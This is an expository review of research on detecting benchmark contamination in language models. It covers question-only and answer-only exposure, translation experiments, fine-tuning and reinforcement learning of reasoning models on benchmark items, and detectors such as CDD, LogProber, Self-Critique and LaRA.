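| Yes | Yes | Question-answer training; question-only training of a model that can work out the answer; separate training on the question's wording and on the answer given the question; no exposure to the item, if near-copies or a strong pattern make the question predictable and the model is confident |
| Yes | No | Question-only training; question-answer training that left the answers varied; no exposure to the item, but near-copies or a strong pattern in the question |
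| No | Yes | Answer-given-question training; light question-answer training; exposure to a paraphrase; no exposure, with a confident model or one whose outputs are narrow in general |
| No | No | No exposure; exposure of any kind too light to detect; reinforcement learning on the item; earlier exposure whose traces later training removed |

When a question is familiar to a model but the model's answers vary, Yax and colleagues infer that it trained on the question alone. The crayon problem shows that this inference can be wrong, since the model in that case had trained on the full solution 30 times.

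A familiar question may not have been in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy from the pretraining data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still finish up to 40% of the passages. They found near-duplicates in the original data for every one of these passages they checked. When they filtered the data much more aggressively, the model could still finish about 1% of the passages, and a larger share of these were simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

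### Do two negatives show that a model is clean?

Yax and colleagues write that if both detectors come back negative, "we can reasonably conclude that the model was not contaminated on the item". Their run at the lowest learning rate can be used to check this. Of the coding tasks the model had trained on, CDD missed three and LogProber caught one, so two or three tested negative on both, as did 55 held-out tasks. About 95% of the tasks with two negatives were therefore held out, compared with half of all the tasks.

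That supports the rule, but almost all of the support comes from CDD. A negative from LogProber alone was almost no evidence there, since LogProber returned negatives for 99 members and all 100 held-out tasks. On MMLU, CDD flagged every item, so no item had two negatives and the rule never applied. An evaluator who wanted to clear a model on a multiple-choice test would have only LogProber's result, and at the lowest learning rate LogProber missed 87 of the 100 members.

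The exposure in that run was also extremely heavy, despite the small steps. Sela tested lighter exposure by adding one copy of each HumanEval problem, over three passes, while again changing few weights. CDD and question familiarity were each right 53% of the time on 64 items, even with thresholds chosen in their favour. Negative results from both methods under those conditions would hardly change an evaluator's estimate of whether the model had trained on the item. These models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones memorise more readily, so the 53% figure may not apply to them.

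Other kinds of training can also hide exposure. When Tao and colleagues put test problems into reinforcement learning, CDD performed close to chance, with an average AUROC of 51% on one model and 50% on another. Perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is to a model, did about as badly when measured on the model's responses. Tao's team did not test question familiarity. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines tests in which a model completes a question from its opening. It found that models fine-tuned from heavily flagged base models showed almost no recall, and therefore advises treating a negative result as weak evidence.

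Exposure too light to detect may sometimes be too light to affect a score, in which case the benchmark still measures the model's ability. Two negative test results don't guarantee this, however, because CDD compares the wording of whole answers. A model could learn to reach the right result more often while still phrasing its solutions differently each time, and its score would rise without any near-copies for CDD to count.

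*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how a model's confidence on a test item changes when another item from the same dataset is placed before it. The extra item usually makes the test item easier to predict if the dataset is unfamiliar, but often makes it harder to predict if the dataset was in the training data, perhaps because it disrupts recall. The share of items that became less probable separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUROC of 99.9%. The method works for whole datasets but can't show whether a model trained on a particular question. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, the method also gave high contamination scores to MMLU questions the model had not seen.

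## Source-only and target-only exposure in translation models

Yax and colleagues never trained a model on answers alone, but Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) tested this with translation in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*. They added test sentences, their reference translations, or both to the pre-training data of two language models. Adding both raised the larger model's scores by up to 30 points out of 100, while adding only one changed them very little.

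Translation suits this question because each test item consists of two texts that make sense on their own. The source sentence serves as the question and the reference translation as the answer. A web page could easily contain one without the other, whereas few pages would contain only a short answer such as "€5".

The scores are in BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words and short phrases match the reference. A model can earn a fair score on sentences it has never seen. For example, the larger model scored 33.6 from German to English before any exposure. But most sentences have many good translations, so a very high score usually means the model has reproduced the reference's wording, which makes BLEU sensitive to memorised answers.

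### Five ways to insert a sentence pair

The two models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, were trained on the same 325 billion tokens, of which 60% were English, 35% other languages and 5% translated texts. The test items came from WMT'23, the 2023 edition of an annual machine translation competition. Kocyigit and colleagues first searched the training data for these items and dropped any whose source or reference had more than 70% of its tokens in a single match. That removed 681 items and left 9,491. Most of the overlaps they found involved only one side of a pair, so one-sided exposure also happens by accident.

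They then trained an unexposed baseline of each size. To test a kind of exposure, they resumed training from a saved checkpoint of the baseline with test items mixed in. An exposed model and its baseline therefore had identical weights up to that checkpoint and nearly identical training data afterwards. They added 1, 10 or 100 copies of each item, either at 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training or spread evenly between 30% and 90%.

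The table shows the five formats with an invented sentence pair. A batch is the group of texts used to compute one update to a model's weights.

| Format | Text in training | Pushed up directly |
|---|---|---|
| Full pair, with the test's prompt | German: Ein Hut kostet fünf Euro. English: A hat costs five euros. | log p(Q) and log p(A given Q) |
| Source only | Ein Hut kostet fünf Euro. | log p(Q) |
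| Target only | A hat costs five euros. | log p(A) |
| Both, split | The two sentences as separate texts in different batches | log p(Q) and log p(A) |
| Both, batched | The two sentences as separate texts in the same batch | log p(Q) and log p(A) |

Source-only exposure corresponds to question-only training, and target-only exposure corresponds to isolated-answer exposure. The split and batched formats include both the German and English sentences, but the German sentence is never in the input while the model learns to predict the English one.

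### One side alone does little

The largest gain from full pairs was about 30 BLEU for the 8B model and 9 for the 1B model. On average, the 8B model gained 2.5 times as much as the 1B model. A second metric, which uses a trained model to judge translation quality, showed the same overall pattern. The next table shows the 8B model's average change in BLEU from its baseline when the items appeared late in training, across the 13 translation directions for which Kocyigit and colleagues list scores.

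| Copies | Source only | Target only | Full pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +2.0 |
| 10 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +8.0 |
| 100 | −0.3 | +1.1 | +14.6 |

If the effects of the two texts simply added up, 100 copies of both would raise the score by about 1 point. The full pair raised it by nearly 15. Forgetting can't explain the difference, because all of these models saw the items at the same stage of training. Forgetting does happen, though. After early exposure to 100 copies of the full pairs, the 8B model's German-to-English score jumped to about 70, then fell to about 40 by the end of training.

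Kocyigit and colleagues conclude that extra copies of one side make no real difference. This is clearly right for source sentences, but their late-exposure scores suggest a slight rise for target sentences. The number of translation directions scoring above the baseline rose from 4 of 13 with one copy to 11 with 100 copies. The largest of these gains was 3.4 points, for English to Czech, compared with 22.2 points from exposure to the full pair. So isolated answers may help a little when a model sees them very often.

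A model might score higher on the test items without recalling them, because translated sentences are good training material and could make it better at translating. To check this, Kocyigit and colleagues also tested the models on WMT'24, the following year's set, which they had not put into training. One-sided exposure changed the scores on the two sets by similar amounts, so they found no sign that it had distorted the WMT'23 results. For the five directions with scores on both sets, 100 late copies of the target sentences added an average of 0.9 points on each set. But without Japanese, the average gains are 1.3 points on WMT'23 and 0.4 on WMT'24, so a small amount of recall is still possible.

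With 100 copies of the full pairs, the same five directions gained 13.8 BLEU points on WMT'23 and 2.9 on WMT'24, so roughly a fifth of the WMT'23 gain could be real improvement. BLEU points on different test sets aren't strictly comparable, but most of the gain must come from the particular sentences in training.

### Both texts without the pairing

Kocyigit and colleagues compared all five formats only when they inserted a single copy of each item late in training. Inserting both sides separately inflated scores more than inserting the target alone, but less than inserting the full pair. The batched format inflated scores more than the split one. This is surprising because neither format trains the model to produce the answer from the question. Perhaps a model that can already translate relates the two sentences through their shared meaning, but the researchers did not investigate the mechanism.

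I would not lean hard on that ordering.

The differences are small, and each comes from a single training run. Even the full pair added only about 2 points at this dose, and much of that was probably not recall, because across the five shared directions it added 1.9 points on WMT'23 and 1.7 on the unexposed WMT'24. The full pair also used the test's own prompt, which gave the model practice in the exact format of the test. The comparison at 100 copies is much better evidence that the pairing matters, but it doesn't include the split and batched formats.

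### Storing an answer and producing it on request

Training on both a sentence and its translation can also fail to raise scores much. Kocyigit and colleagues added Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba sentences with their English translations to training data that otherwise deliberately excluded those languages. After 100 copies of each pair, the 8B model's score went from 0.1 to 0.7 for Acehnese, from 1.5 to 1.8 for Wolof and from 1.4 to 1.3 for Yoruba. The translations were into English, the model's strongest language, and the same treatment raised its German-to-English score by 14 points. The most likely explanation is that the model couldn't process a Wolof sentence well enough to use it as a cue.

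These results suggest that storing the text of an answer is different from being able to produce it when asked. Target-only exposure can raise log p(A) with almost no change in log p(A | Q), which the score depends on.

This reading assumes that the models stored the inserted texts, but Kocyigit and colleagues report neither question familiarity for the source sentences nor an equivalent measure for the targets. If the 8B model had forgotten the target sentences, its failure to use them would be unsurprising. Results from Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, make forgetting less likely, at least for 100 copies. They inserted Wikipedia passages into the pre-training data of an 8B model that trained on 100 billion tokens. The model predicted the passages measurably better after 4 copies and began to recite them better at 16. A larger training set weakened the effect, so a single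 copy among 325 billion tokens may have had almost no effect.

### An answer learned from another question

Translation researchers also speak of "target-side memorisation", which, despite its name, usually doesn't result from target-only exposure. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines Bloomz, a 7-billion-parameter model whose fine-tuning data included FLORES-200, a test set with the same sentences in many languages. From English to Tamil, Bloomz scored 87.6 on FLORES and below 1 on two other test sets, because it could reproduce the Tamil references but could hardly translate into Tamil.

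Bloomz didn't need the original source sentence to recall the reference translation. Tan and colleagues had another model translate the Portuguese sentences into Vietnamese, then had Bloomz translate the result into Tamil. The new Vietnamese text differed considerably from the official version (31 BLEU), yet Bloomz's Tamil output scored 79. Names may have served as cues, since they often remained intact even in poor translations. Replacing every name, number and date in the source lowered Bloomz's scores by 10 to 20 points. But Llama 3.1 8B, the comparison model, also lost about 10 points, though it reportedly had not trained on FLORES. A correct translation of an altered sentence no longer matches the old reference, so lost recall can explain only part of Bloomz's drop.

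The documentation for Bloomz doesn't specify which translation directions the model was trained on, so Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on FLORES pairs between English and ten other languages. Scores rose in most directions that were not in the training data, such as German to Tamil, by up to 16 points. But a measure of similarity in meaning fell in most directions, so the model seems to have recited some reference translations while getting worse at translating the other sentences.

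In these cases, the answer had always appeared with some version of its question, so the model could reach it from another sentence with the same meaning. Target-only exposure includes no version of the question. A model may therefore recall a memorised answer to a question it never saw in that wording, or even in that language, if it learned the answer from an equivalent question.

Toutou, Harb and Basta (2026), in *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation*, found unplanned overlap between training and test data in hieroglyphic-to-German translation. Of the 50 German test references, 16 also appeared in the training data, often paired with a quite different inscription. Five models scored between 60 and 84 BLEU on those items and between 31 and 39 on the rest. But 13 of the 16 were stock medical instructions, such as "Werde gekocht" ("be boiled"), which occurs 87 times in training.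 Short formulas like these may be easier to translate anyway, and their hieroglyphs also overlapped heavily with the training data on average, so the gap is only weak evidence of memorised answers.

### How firmly the result holds

Kocyigit and colleagues used one random initialisation per model size and one ordering of the data, and their scores for individual language pairs fluctuated between checkpoints. Jiang and colleagues trained each of their small GPT-2 models three times, which gives an idea of how much scores can vary by chance. On a summarisation test, the unexposed models averaged 16.4 on a word-overlap score, with a standard deviation of 0.9 between runs. Adding the articles without their summaries raised the average to 17.9. The metrics and models differ from those in the translation study, but a one-point change in a single run deserves little weight, while a gain of nearly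 15 points deserves much more.

The 8B model benefited more than the 1B model from seeing both sides separately instead of the target alone. If this advantage keeps growing with model size, a much larger model might connect a question in one document with its answer in another well enough for the pairing to matter less. However, results from two model sizes and one copy per item are not enough to establish a trend.

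The translation models also had no fine-tuning after pre-training. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, inserted five copies of mathematics and coding test items, with answers, near the start of a 25-billion-token training run. By the end of the run, the exposed models did about as well as the unexposed ones. After fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on separate training problems, a gap of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points opened in almost every case. Source-only or target-only exposure that has no visible effect on a base model's scores might also affect them after further training, though this experiment used only complete items.

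### Would short answers behave alike?

Translation is close to the best case for isolated-answer exposure, because a translation restates everything in its source. A model that has stored a translation can use the names and other details in it to recognise when it is needed. Short answers lack these details. "€5" contains nothing specific to the scarf question, and the letter B, which every model has seen many times, doesn't indicate which exam questions it answers. The link to the question should therefore matter even more when a model has to write a short answer itself than it did in translation.

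Once a model has learned the link, a short answer should be easier to recall. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pre-trained small models on competition mathematics problems with full solutions. After training on 316 copies, switching from choosing the most probable token at each step to ordinary random sampling cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and eliminated nearly all of it on solutions of around 400 tokens. The model can go wrong at each token it recites, so a one-letter answer leaves only one chance of error.

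The link can also depend on the exact wording. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems but kept the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero. Their largest model had 344 million parameters, so it may have been too weak to recognise the same problem in new words, as Bloomz could with sentences. But Wei and colleagues saw a similar failure with short answers in an 8-billion-parameter model. After training on paraphrased MMLU questions with the correct answers, the model performed at chance on the original wording.

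A model can even store a one-word answer alongside its question and then not use it. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) pre-trained BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on short texts followed by sentiment labels. In one setting, BERT filled in the right label 15 percentage points more often for texts it had seen than for unseen ones. After they fine-tuned it to classify sentiment, its advantage on the seen texts was less than one point.

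Multiple-choice tests could be an exception to this, because the model only has to prefer one option to the others. Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and put one sentence from each pair into the training data, with no question attached. When the data contained about four or more copies of a sentence, the models assigned it a higher probability than the other sentence in the pair more often than chance would predict. If an evaluator scores a multiple-choice test by the probability of each option's text, seeing the right option on its own in training might similarly lead a model to choose it. Kocyigit and colleagues' experiment could not reveal this effect, because a translation model has to write out its answer and has no options to compare.

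## Reasoning models trained on benchmark questions

The answers to Yax and colleagues' seven puzzles were only a few words long, but a reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, often over thousands of tokens. Training it on a benchmark item therefore usually means training it on a short question followed by pages of solution. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained models this way and looked for traces of the training in the questions and the responses separately. They found fairly clear traces in the models' responses but almost none in the models' predictions of the questions' wording.

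### Training on half of each benchmark

Wang and colleagues used six benchmarks: 674 competition problems from OlympiadBench, 272 problems from Minerva Math, 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, 40 problems from the AMC 2023 school contest, and 30 each from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder contest. They added a random half of each benchmark to the training data and held back the other half.

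Most of these benchmarks come without worked solutions, so the researchers had a stronger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, write them. It attempted each question up to 64 times, and the researchers kept a correct attempt if there was one. If every attempt failed, they trained on a wrong one. QwQ solved only 57% of Minerva Math, so many of the exposed questions from that benchmark came with an incorrect answer.

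The researchers mixed three copies of each chosen item with 10,000 other reasoning examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture for five passes, so it trained on each item 15 times. They then measured pass@1, the share of questions answered correctly in one attempt, averaged over the six benchmarks. It was about 27% before this training, 38.41% after training on the other examples alone, and 47.23% with the benchmark items included. Exposure to the items therefore added almost 9 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which trained on nine copies of each item, went from 33.3% to 40.7%.

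The appendix gives the training loss as −log p(response | question). This loss trains the model to predict the response given the question, but not to predict the question itself, which is masked as the seven puzzles were.

### Question tokens against response tokens

An outside evaluator would not have QwQ's solutions, so Wang and colleagues didn't use them for detection. They had the trained model write eight new responses to each question and scored those. The response score therefore measures how confident the model is in its own responses, rather than how well it has memorized the solution it trained on. The question score measures how well the model predicts the question's wording.

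The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5, averaged over the six benchmarks. LiRA, the reference comparison, divides the model's average log-probability by that of another reasoning model to correct for texts that are easy or hard for any model to predict.

| Score | Question tokens | Question and response | Response tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 52.2% | 65.7% | 75.5% |
| Average over the 20% least probable tokens | 49.0% | 63.2% | 75.0% |
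| Average over the 20% most probable tokens | 58.7% | 69.5% | 69.8% |
| Reference comparison (LiRA) | 47.5% | 77.9% | 89.1% |

Adding the question's tokens to the response's made detection worse in every row. Some questions are much easier to predict than others for reasons unrelated to training, so their tokens probably added noise to a useful signal.

The 58.7% in the third row is weak evidence of a trace in the questions because it comes mostly from the small benchmarks. The averages give the 30 problems of AIME 2025 the same weight as the 674 of OlympiadBench. With 15 members and 15 non-members, an AUROC can easily land ten points from 50% by chance, while with 337 of each the typical error is about two points. On OlympiadBench, the score based on the most probable question tokens was 49%, and the reference comparison reached 85% from the responses and 50% from the questions.

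Qwen2.5's pre-training data probably included some public mathematics problems, such as those in MATH-500, and this earlier exposure could have obscured the results. But the researchers split each benchmark at random, so it should affect both halves about equally. The AIME 2025 problems also date from after Qwen2.5's pre-training. On these problems, the reference comparison separated members from non-members perfectly using the responses, but scored 42% using the questions, which is within the range expected by chance for so few items.

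A question also has far fewer tokens than eight long responses, so its score is noisier. This noise can't be the whole explanation, because Sela's question-based detector picked out every GSM8K problem after one model had trained on both the questions and their answers. Masking is the more likely reason, but Wang and colleagues did not test this directly by training a version with the questions in the target.

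This extends Yax and colleagues' result from seven puzzles to 622 benchmark items with long worked responses. It also makes the result more useful to evaluators, because the held-back halves show how often a question the model hasn't seen looks as familiar as one it has.

Wang and colleagues found that average log-probability detected training on benchmark questions better from the reasoning (AUROC 75.0%) than from the text after it (64.0%). CDD, which looks for repeated answers, reached only 55.8%, even though they let near-copies differ by up to 50% of the response's length instead of 5%. Long responses to the same question rarely share their wording, which is the opposite of the problem CDD had with one-letter answers on MMLU.

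### Confidence on questions the model never saw

Wang and colleagues also took four models that were already good at reasoning and trained them on the benchmark items alone, for seven passes. A model based on Llama 8B improved from 48.4% to 60.1%, and one based on Qwen 14B improved from 59.8% to 69.2%. One based on Qwen 7B improved less, from 54.4% to 57.1%.

This time, the average log-probability of the responses only weakly distinguished exposed questions from held-back ones, with AUROCs between 55% and 63%. Log-probabilities from before and after training showed that the models had become more confident in their responses to the exposed questions, as expected, but their confidence on the held-back questions had risen by a similar margin. The researchers suggest that the models had learned knowledge and ways of reasoning that carried over to similar problems.

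That may be right, but confidence can also rise without new mathematical ability. All the training solutions came from QwQ, so a model that had learned QwQ's style would predict its own next words more confidently on any competition problem. Yax and colleagues saw something similar on coding tasks, where heavy fine-tuning made the answers to unseen tasks more uniform.

Either explanation is a problem for a detector that compares test items with unseen items of the same kind. The detector uses the unseen items as a baseline for how the model behaves without exposure, but training on similar items has changed how the model responds to them too. An AUROC near 50% therefore shows only that the detector can't distinguish the two groups, not that training had no effect on the model's responses to them.

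Wang and colleagues also found that further training can weaken the traces in a model's responses while much of the inflated score remains.

### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

Many reasoning models go through a kind of training in which no worked solution appears at all. In reinforcement learning with checked answers (often called RLVR, for "verifiable rewards"), a program marks the model's final answers and training makes the successful responses more probable. A common version works like this for the scarf question:

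1. The model reads the question and writes, say, 32 responses.
2. A program compares each final answer with the stored answer, €5, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 8 of the 32 responses are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.
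4. Training raises the probability of the responses with positive values and lowers the probability of the others.

Leaving out refinements that keep the training stable, the quantity to increase is

Σ aᵢ log p(Rᵢ | Q)

where Rᵢ is the model's i-th response and aᵢ is its value from step 3. The question appears only as the condition, to the right of the bar. No term rewards the model for predicting "A scarf costs €210 more than a hat". The stored answer doesn't appear either, because the program uses it only for marking. The model never reads "€5" unless it writes it.

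This is another way for a test item to enter training. As in answer-given-question training, the question is context, but here the model itself writes the target text. What the model learns also depends on what it can already do. If all 32 responses are wrong, or all are right, every aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing about that question from the rewards, although it has processed the question 32 times.

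Tao and colleagues attribute the poor results of existing detectors to this difference in objectives. Most detectors detect text with unusually high probability, but when training raises the probability of whatever output earned a reward, there may be no fixed text to detect.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in a controlled experiment in *From Representation to Readout*. They picked 128 MATH-500 problems that Qwen2-7B solved in some but not all of 32 attempts, so that the rewards would differ between attempts. They held out 64 of these and trained on the other 64, which made up a tenth of the training questions. They measured the probability the model assigned to the benchmark's written solution to each problem, given the question.

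| Training | AUROC from the written solutions |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions, one pass | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions, two passes | 90.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, matched to two passes | 49.4% |

Reinforcement learning made the written solutions less probable, by the same amount whether or not the model had trained on their questions. The model was learning its own way to solve problems, which need not resemble the textbook way.

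Its accuracy did differ between the groups. Before training, Qwen2-7B answered correctly in 14.1% of attempts on the members and 13.2% on the non-members. After training, the figures were 17.0% and 8.8%. The final gap of 8.2 points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 15.9, so its size is very uncertain. The gap grew more because the model got worse on the non-members than because it got better on the members, which is odd because training raised its accuracy on the whole set of training questions from 54.9% to 71.8%. With only 64 problems in each group, this is only weak evidence that exposure affected the answers.

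Wang and colleagues found that including benchmark questions in a round of reinforcement learning had no clear effect on scores. The models had previously trained only on other examples. Qwen2.5 scored 39.7% with the benchmark questions and 40.5% without them, and Llama scored 37.6% with them and 35.4% without. Each question appeared only twice, so more exposure might well have a larger effect.

### Questions that became more probable anyway

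The reinforcement learning objective has no term for the question, so one might expect training to leave the question's wording about as surprising to the model as before. Tao and colleagues make a similar assumption. They write that reinforcement learning changes the distribution of responses "rather than the likelihood of the prompt", so they adapted the older detectors to score responses.

Barbero and colleagues measured a rise in question probabilities that doesn't fit that assumption well. They studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers trained it from the Qwen2.5 base model with reinforcement learning and published the training data. They calculated the probability of each of the 142,770 training questions, without its answer, under both the base model and the trained one, and counted how many questions exceeded thresholds spaced by factors of ten. Many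 questions had higher probabilities after reinforcement learning.

The millionfold increase for some of them, from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, is spread over all the tokens of a question, so the increase per token is much smaller. For a 30-token question, a millionfold increase would raise the typical probability per token from about 0.43 to 0.68. If every token were equally surprising, the Safe Score would fall from about 2.6 to 1.8. Both scores are above LogProber's threshold of 1, so it would classify the question as unfamiliar in both cases.

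Barbero and colleagues consider memorisation a possible explanation for the increase. But their main comparison has no group of similar questions that were kept out of training, so it is hard to tell whether the model learned something about these particular questions or became better at predicting competition mathematics in general. If it became better in general, unseen questions would show an increase too. Wang and colleagues saw a shared increase of this kind in the models' responses, though after fine-tuning and not after reinforcement learning.

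Barbero and colleagues also point out the opposite limitation, that the probability of an exact question can stay low when a model has learned the type of question, such as "find the roots of this polynomial", but not the particular polynomial.

A question's wording can apparently become more or less predictable to a model as a side effect of training, depending on how the model is trained. In Chatterjee and colleagues' experiment, training on responses alone made prompts less predictable, whereas many questions became more predictable here.

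### Looking for narrow reasoning

If reinforcement learning leaves little trace in the probability of fixed texts, a detector might look at how the model behaves instead. Tao and colleagues start from the observation that this training tends to narrow a model's output to a few rewarded ways of solving a problem. They expect the narrowing to be strongest on questions from the training data. Their detector, Self-Critique, tests whether the model can get off its usual path:

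1. Have the model answer the question, choosing the most probable token at every step.
2. Show it the question again along with that answer, and ask for a different solution.
3. At each step of both answers, calculate the entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when the model is certain.
4. Compare the two sequences of entropies, with a penalty if one answer is much longer than the other. A high similarity is a sign of exposure.

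Suppose the entropies in the first answer are 0, 1, 0, 1. If the second answer gives the same sequence, the similarity is 1. If it gives 1, 0, 1, 0, the similarity is 0. If it gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the patterns match but the lengths are four and five, so the similarity is 0.8.

Tao and colleagues tested this on two sets of AIME problems and two sets of generated logic puzzles. Self-Critique had an average AUROC of 70% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 64% on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. The best of the older detectors averaged 59% and 54%, and most were near 50%. In a separate test on GSM8K, Self-Critique worked better on questions with weaker signs of earlier exposure, which suggests that traces from pre-training can hide those from reinforcement learning.

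A model that knows only one good way to solve a problem may repeat its approach, so high similarity doesn't prove that it has seen the question.

Self-Critique did much worse in *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). They built a benchmark from the public training data of OLMo 2, a family of fully open models, and matched the vocabulary of members and non-members so closely that a classifier that saw only the texts could not tell the two groups apart. Self-Critique averaged 47% on data from reinforcement learning and from an earlier stage that trains on people's preferences between responses. The best detector overall, a simple one that divides a text's log-probability by its compressed size, averaged only 68% across all training stages.

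Mathematics questions from the reinforcement-learning stage were an exception. On these, the better detectors averaged 90% for GSM8K and 74% for MATH. OLMo 2 had also trained on GSM8K in an earlier stage that used next-token prediction, which may account for much of the GSM8K trace, so the GSM8K score may not contradict Dai and colleagues' result. When a detector flags a question from a finished model's reinforcement-learning data, an evaluator can't assume that reinforcement learning left the trace.

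### Reading the model's internal state

*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of memorisation in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while the model reads a text. The method creates several questions similar to the one under test and blanks out important information in each, as in "A scarf costs [blank] more than a hat". It records the activations for the full and blanked versions, then measures how far the blanks shift them, whether the shift has the same direction as for the similar questions, and how much the activations vary when the blanked question is reworded. Gwak and colleagues expect the activations for a memorised question to change a lot when a key fact is removed but only a little when the wording changes.

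The detector was tested on three public models trained with reinforcement learning, using 30 known training questions for each. The table compares its AUROC with those of two other detectors.

| Model | LaRA | Self-Critique | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 80% | 44% | 73% |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 63% | 70% | 68% |
| Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 54% | 42% | 49% |

LaRA did well on LIMR, but the evidence that it detects exposure is weak. The members came from each model's training data, while the 30 non-members were always AIME 2026 problems. A detector might respond to differences the groups could have in source, age or difficulty. With 30 questions in each group, chance can easily move an AUROC by seven or eight points, so the 63% and 54% are hard to distinguish from guessing.

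The other detectors' results add to the doubt. Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of the least probable tokens, scored 26% on LIMR, 32% on Eurus and 50% on Olmo. These scores are almost mirror images of the perplexity results, although the two measures usually rank texts similarly by probability. One of them was probably scored in reverse. If so, it isn't clear whether the training questions were more or less probable than the AIME ones.

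LaRA also needs access to the model's activations and a set of questions known to be clean. An evaluator can get both for an open model, but a company that offers its model only through an online service would have to run the test itself.

### How much an unfamiliar question counts for

Unfamiliar wording is evidence against a model's exposure to a question only to the extent that exposure would have made the wording familiar. Repeated pre-training on the question with its answer probably would have done so, as Yax and colleagues argue.

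Training a model to produce answers given questions does not seem to make the questions themselves more familiar to it. On OlympiadBench, the reference comparison ranked a question from the training set above one from outside it 50% of the time, no better than chance. An evaluator who found a question unfamiliar would have learned almost nothing about whether it was in the training set, even though the model had trained on each solution in that set 15 times.

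For reinforcement learning, the value of finding a question unfamiliar to a model depends on whether training makes the questions it uses more familiar than similar questions held back. Barbero and colleagues' measurement doesn't settle this, and Dai and colleagues held questions back but scored the solutions, not the questions. Wang and colleagues ran a rough test. After training models on questions with solutions, they included the same questions in reinforcement learning, then had the models complete each question from its first 80%. The AUROC for distinguishing these questions from held-back ones was 53% for Qwen2.5 and 54% for Llama. Even after both kinds of exposure, the models were hardly better at completing the questions they had trained on, though a finer measure such as log-probability might have detected a difference.

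A question's unfamiliarity to a model is therefore some evidence about pre-training, but very little about the stages that turn a base model into a reasoning model. To check those stages, an evaluator would do better to search the developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data for the question. Wang and colleagues also want developers to release more checkpoints from the middle of training. An evaluator could then find the stage at which a benchmark score jumped and check whether the model's score on newly written questions of the same kind rose at the same point.

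## Completing and answering truncated mathematics problems

An evaluator can show a model only the start of a question and let it write the rest, instead of scoring how well it predicts the question. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, then let the model keep writing to see whether it would reach the right answer without being given the full question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba trained for mathematics, often filled in the missing text and answered correctly on an older benchmark, but almost never did both on newer ones.

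The researchers cut each problem to the first 80%, 60% or 40% of its length. These problems have no answer options, so removing the whole question, as an evaluator can in a multiple-choice test, would leave nothing to give the model. The model received the fragment as plain text, without chat formatting, and continued it by taking the most probable token at every step. The partial-prompt completion rate is the share of problems whose missing text the model restores exactly. The partial-prompt answer accuracy is the share of problems for which the model's continuation contains the right final answer.

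Write Q₁ for the part of the question that the model sees and Q₂ for the missing part. The log-probability of the continuation splits in the same way as before:

log p(Q₂, A | Q₁) = log p(Q₂ | Q₁) + log p(A | Q₁, Q₂)

The first term on the right concerns the missing text, and the second is the ordinary test of answering a complete question. Once a model has written Q₂ correctly, its input contains the whole question, so it should answer about as well as if the evaluator had supplied Q₂.

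### A problem about 2²⁴

One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, is to count the whole numbers n above 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. A number n qualifies if it divides 24. For example, 3 qualifies because 2²⁴ = (2⁸)³. The divisors above 1 are 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24, so the answer is 7.

Wu and colleagues kept only the first 40% of this problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose base model from the same family, completed the question word for word, reasoned through it and answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a base model of similar size from Meta, wrote a different question about the divisors of n, added five answer options and chose 16.

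Llama's continuation doesn't show that it is bad at mathematics, because many problems could begin with those words. The fragment mentions neither 2²⁴ nor perfect powers, so a model couldn't have worked out the missing text through mathematical skill. Qwen2.5-7B had almost certainly trained on this problem or a very close copy.

### Older and newer benchmarks

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. LiveMathBench contains 100 problems from May 2025, after the release of both models.

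| Benchmark | Share shown | Qwen restored the rest | Qwen answered correctly | Llama restored the rest | Llama answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 100% | – | 72.2% | – | 1.6% |
| MATH-500 | 80% | 65.8% | 63.8% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| MATH-500 | 60% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| MATH-500 | 40% | 39.2% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100% | – | 7.0% | – | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench | 80% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
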